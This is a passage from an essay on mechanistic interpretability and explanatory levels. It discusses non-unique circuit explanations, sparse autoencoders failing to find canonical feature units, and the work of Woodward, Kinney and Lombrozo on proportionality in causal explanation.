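| Search | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first, then interpretation | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first, then placement | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

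Some of these candidates are compatible. For example, two circuits can each be sufficient for XOR. A conflict arises only if someone claims that the network uses one circuit and not the other. Deleting the rest of the network shows what a circuit can do by itself, which may differ from what it does in the intact network.

Some of the ambiguity may also come from treating every neuron as two-valued. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count only 0 as "off", the neuron looks like an OR gate. If we count both 0 and 1 as "off", it looks like an AND gate. Keeping all three values would avoid this choice, and under (P\*) it would be preferable if later neurons responded differently to each value.

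These points explain less of the result for placements, which had already passed intervention tests. An unrestricted alignment map can match a network to any algorithm for its task, but the rivals here appeared even when each step needed its own region of activations.

Such conflicts also occur in published research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two apparently valid explanations of the same model that propose inconsistent mechanisms. They recommend choosing between rivals by their virtues, one of which is being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

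log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Requiring an explanation to be better than all its near neighbours rules out needless additions, but several very different explanations could each meet that requirement. Simplicity doesn't guarantee a single best explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and explanations can rank differently on these measures. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to identify a single explanation in their experiments.

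Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but give the same experimental predictions. Two explanations of a network are equivalent in this way only if they imply the same result for every intervention. If one circuit includes a neuron and another leaves it out, they may imply different results for disabling that neuron, which is easy to test.

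### Features without a natural size

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find the one correct set of units at the level of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features from the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two autoencoders for a Gemma model.

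To test completeness, they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction of the activations carried information the smaller set had missed, while one that made it worse mostly repeated what was already there. Features whose directions were unlike any in the smaller set tended to help. In the set of 1,536 features, they found 657 that were unlike any in the set of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

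Larger sets of features are more complete, but their features are often less atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use one for a blue square. Training rewards the second solution because fewer features are active for each input.

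To test whether features can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions. For example, the parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, German and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

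The decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so a feature like the one for Einstein may contain more than its listed parts. The decomposition also doesn't show that the network uses those parts separately, which depends on how later layers respond to them. If later layers respond to blue in the same way for every shape, then colour and shape are good variables, and nine separate features would hide this. If they respond to blue squares in a way that colour and shape separately don't explain, a feature for the combination may be needed. Training an autoencoder doesn't test which is the case, because it rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction.

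Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their evidence shows that making the autoencoder larger is unlikely to produce canonical units, though they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and another method might still find them.

### Treating the level as a hypothesis

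Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose that researchers treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. They warn that people often assume a behaviour is organized at whatever level their method gave promising results. Researchers should first state exactly what needs explaining and then test the levels next to the chosen one. For example, if a single neuron seems to carry some information, they can check whether the rest of the population also carries it. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to them.

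Under the proposal, researchers also look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider their original choice of level. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training while the components that carry it out change. They also cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders may learn different individual features that occupy the same subspace. In both cases the coarser description is more stable.

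Preferring stable descriptions is good advice for generalizing, but a less stable description may be the best explanation of what one network does today. Hu and colleagues accept that the search may end with several levels, each capturing a different part of the mechanism. Their principles are a procedure for gathering evidence, so they leave open what to do when two explanations pass every test.

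### What needs explaining and what detail costs

As Woodward grants, the best level depends on what is being explained, which people choose because it interests them. Given a gas's temperature and pressure, quantum details are irrelevant to much of its behaviour, but physicists need quantum mechanics to explain how much heat it takes to warm the gas. Once someone has chosen what to explain, whether one variable screens off another is a fact about the system.

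People sometimes leave out a detail, even though it affects the explanandum, because including it isn't worth the trouble. Two people could then agree about the explanandum and the causal facts and still choose different explanations.

In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo argue that people routinely make simpler causal claims than proportionality seems to recommend. People say that smoking causes lung cancer, not that smoking at least 100,000 high-tar cigarettes over twenty years does, although the longer claim captures more of the dependence. Kinney and Lombrozo knew of no study that had tested this preference directly for general causal claims, but they cite related evidence, including an experiment in which people asked to explain why things belonged to a category tended to rely on one feature that fitted most cases instead of an awkward combination that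 fitted all of them.

In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward points out that his own examples, such as the temperature of a gas, lose almost no relevant detail. He agrees that people often do give up such detail, and he distinguishes two reasons. They may gain something else useful in causal reasoning, such as a claim that applies to more situations, or they may save time, memory or effort in communicating.

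Some apparent losses of detail may be changes in what is being explained. Someone who says smoking causes cancer may want to explain only why smokers get it more often than non-smokers, and the brand of cigarette adds little to that explanation. But other losses are real. Suppose someone can monitor only h1 in the two-neuron network and wants to know when the answer will be "yes". The table compares the full rule with two rules they could use.

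| Rule for predicting "yes" | States predicted correctly | "Yes" states missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 is at least 2 | 12 of 16 | 1 | 3 |
| h1 is at least 1 | 10 of 16 | 0 | 6 |
| h1 + h2 is at least 4 | 16 of 16 | 0 | 0 |

If "yes" meant that a model was about to do something dangerous, the second rule might be better for h1, even though it is right less often. That judgement depends on how bad each kind of error would be, which changes neither the numbers in the table nor the fact that both rules omit something on which the answer depends. Kinney and Lombrozo are right that a detail can be worth discarding, but that doesn't make it irrelevant to the effect.

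### What people mean by a level

Some of the trouble arises because the word "level" has several meanings. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward distinguishes three. The first is composition, where a whole is at a higher level than its parts. The second is independence, where explaining what happens at one level doesn't require most of the detail at another. The third is tractability, where two sets of variables belong to different levels because nobody can calculate one from the other.

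Sorting things into levels by composition can give a different result from sorting them by independence. Nuclei and electrons are both parts of a molecule, so by composition they belong at the same level. But a chemist can ignore most of what happens inside a nucleus, given its mass and charge, and can't ignore how the electrons behave, so independence separates them.

Woodward himself takes the deflationary view that talk of levels is a way of making local claims about which variables are irrelevant given others. In the two-neuron network, for example, T is at a higher level than the sum s for the yes/no answer but not for the numerical score, because once T is fixed, s makes no further difference to the answer but still affects the score. Ranking levels by composition would put neither variable above the other, because both describe the same layer.

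He doesn't conclude that people should stop talking about levels, because the different notions of level often agree. For instance, the parts of a cell usually interact more strongly with each other than with parts of distant cells. The agreement may be weaker in a neural network. A direction can span thousands of neurons but affect the next layer as a single number, while a nearby neuron affects the output by a separate route.
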